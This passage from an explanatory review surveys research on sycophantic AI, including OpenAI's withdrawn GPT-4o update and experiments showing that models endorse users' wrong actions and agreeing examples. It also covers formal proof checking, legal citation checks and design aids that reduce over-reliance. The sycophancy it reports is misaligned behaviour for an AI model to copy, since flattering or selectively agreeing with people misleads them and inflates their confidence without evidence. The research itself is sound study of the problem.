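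Steyvers and colleagues suspect that this kind of training helps explain why models sound surer than they are, since raters tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Another cause they suggest is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely text to follow is text that supports it. They tested neither idea, and both could be right.

### Sycophancy

People also tend to like being agreed with, and a model can learn to agree with them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal, and that this may have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had scored well in tests before its release, and users in a small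 trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. The company had made several changes at once, so its explanation is plausible but not certain.

Milder sycophancy was common in other models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, even though the community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong.

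In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a franker one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model ended up feeling more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. If a company trained its model on these ratings, the model would become more sycophantic.

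A machine can mislead someone by agreeing with them, without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6. They told a chatbot their guess, saw another set that fitted the rule, and guessed again. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something like "numbers that go up by two".

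| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction (GPT-5.1's usual behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Even a perfectly logical person could fall for this. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 20. There are 1,000 ordered sets of three even numbers, counting repeats, and only eight of them go up by two. A random example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 8, 10, 12 if the rule is "even numbers", and a 1 in 8 chance, 125 times higher, if the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". So someone who thinks the two rules equally likely and sees 8, 10, 12 should become more than 99% sure of the narrow rule. But that reasoning is correct only if the example is random. If the chatbot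 picked it to fit the person's guess, the chatbot would have shown it under either rule, so it is no evidence for one over the other.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this. Suppose people choose guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, and then see examples that fit those guesses. Each person grows more certain, but on average the group gets no closer to the truth.

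The number game was artificial, nothing was at stake, and the chatbot wasn't instructed to test people's guesses. People can also ask for an example that would prove them wrong, if they think to do so.

Sycophancy can also come from training a model to be friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on replies rewritten in a warmer style. The share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when users stated a false belief. The increase was larger still when users said they were sad. Training three of the models on cold, blunt replies did not have this effect. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the change.

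*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides evidence against the most serious fears. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after these discussions, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided without a chatbot. On questions with a right answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the results, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

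These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and Batista because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a franker one, Batista and Griffiths compared different ways of choosing examples, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. A flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one but still better than none if it supplies useful facts.

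The experiments give conflicting results about what users want. When Conlon and Schwardmann told their chatbot to be even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less. Perhaps people like some flattery but not too much, as the complaints about GPT-4o also suggest. In that case, market pressure would keep models mildly sycophantic without making them increasingly so.

### Answers that software can check

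For some tasks, nobody has to judge how convincing an answer is. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how confident they sound or how long it is, so people can rely on the Riemann proof without reading it.

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement is the one people had in mind. Suppose someone wants to prove that every number x between 0 and 1 has some property, but types the limits in the wrong order, as "1 < x and x < 0". No such number exists, so the statement is true whatever the property is. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, but that proof wouldn't show that the numbers between 0 and 1 have the property.

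People therefore have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the author hasn't added an assumption that makes the theorem much easier to prove. This is far less reading than the proof. It is easiest for a famous problem, because experts have already agreed on a formal version and software can compare the author's statement with it. For a new theorem, somebody has to decide whether the formal statement captures the idea.

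In most work, software can check only a few parts this well. Hicks describes what it takes to catch different mistakes in a legal document.

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Looking up the citation |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| A case that a later court overturned | A service that tracks later decisions |
| A concession that hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

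Software can do the first check almost as mechanically as Lean checks a proof. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a tool that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million. The last check requires judgement, and Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to.

A fall in citations to invented cases is weak evidence that legal documents have become more reliable overall. As tools remove the errors that are easy to check, a growing share of the remaining errors will look like ordinary legal writing. A judge who finds that every citation is real may also trust the argument more than it deserves.

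### Which aids help people judge

Researchers have tried several ways to help people judge answers that software can't check.

One way to help people notice a model's errors is to word its answers to show how confident it is. When Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording, people trusted answers less if they began with "I am not sure" than if they began with "I am sure". Matching the wording to the model's actual confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. It did not help them answer the questions, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. It would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask an expert. The researchers showed people answers with various wordings and afterwards picked out the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so they didn't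 test a chatbot that worked this way.

Showing people an AI's explanations has had mixed results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiments in the 2024 review of human–AI teams. Teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone when people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the correct answers (g = −0.31), and tended to do better when people got both (g = 0.30).

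The positive figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 comparisons and its margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the figure fits the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, in which people had to find out the correct answers before they learned to reject an assistant that was always wrong. An explanation may help people learn when to trust a machine if they can see whether it was right, and otherwise may mainly make the machine more convincing.

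Many people never get such feedback. A forecaster learns whether an event happened, but a patient who stays home and recovers may never find out whether the chatbot's diagnosis was right.

Sources seem to help more directly. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources. But the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca also had what looked like sources, and citations protect readers only if they open them or know that someone else has.

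Making people stop and think also reduced their reliance on wrong advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with healthier ones, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice with an explanation, but still followed it fairly often. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard.

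Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. A company that chose features by user ratings would probably remove those designs, for much the same reason that training on thumbs-up ratings can make a model more sycophantic. A hospital or law firm could still require its staff to write down their own answer first.
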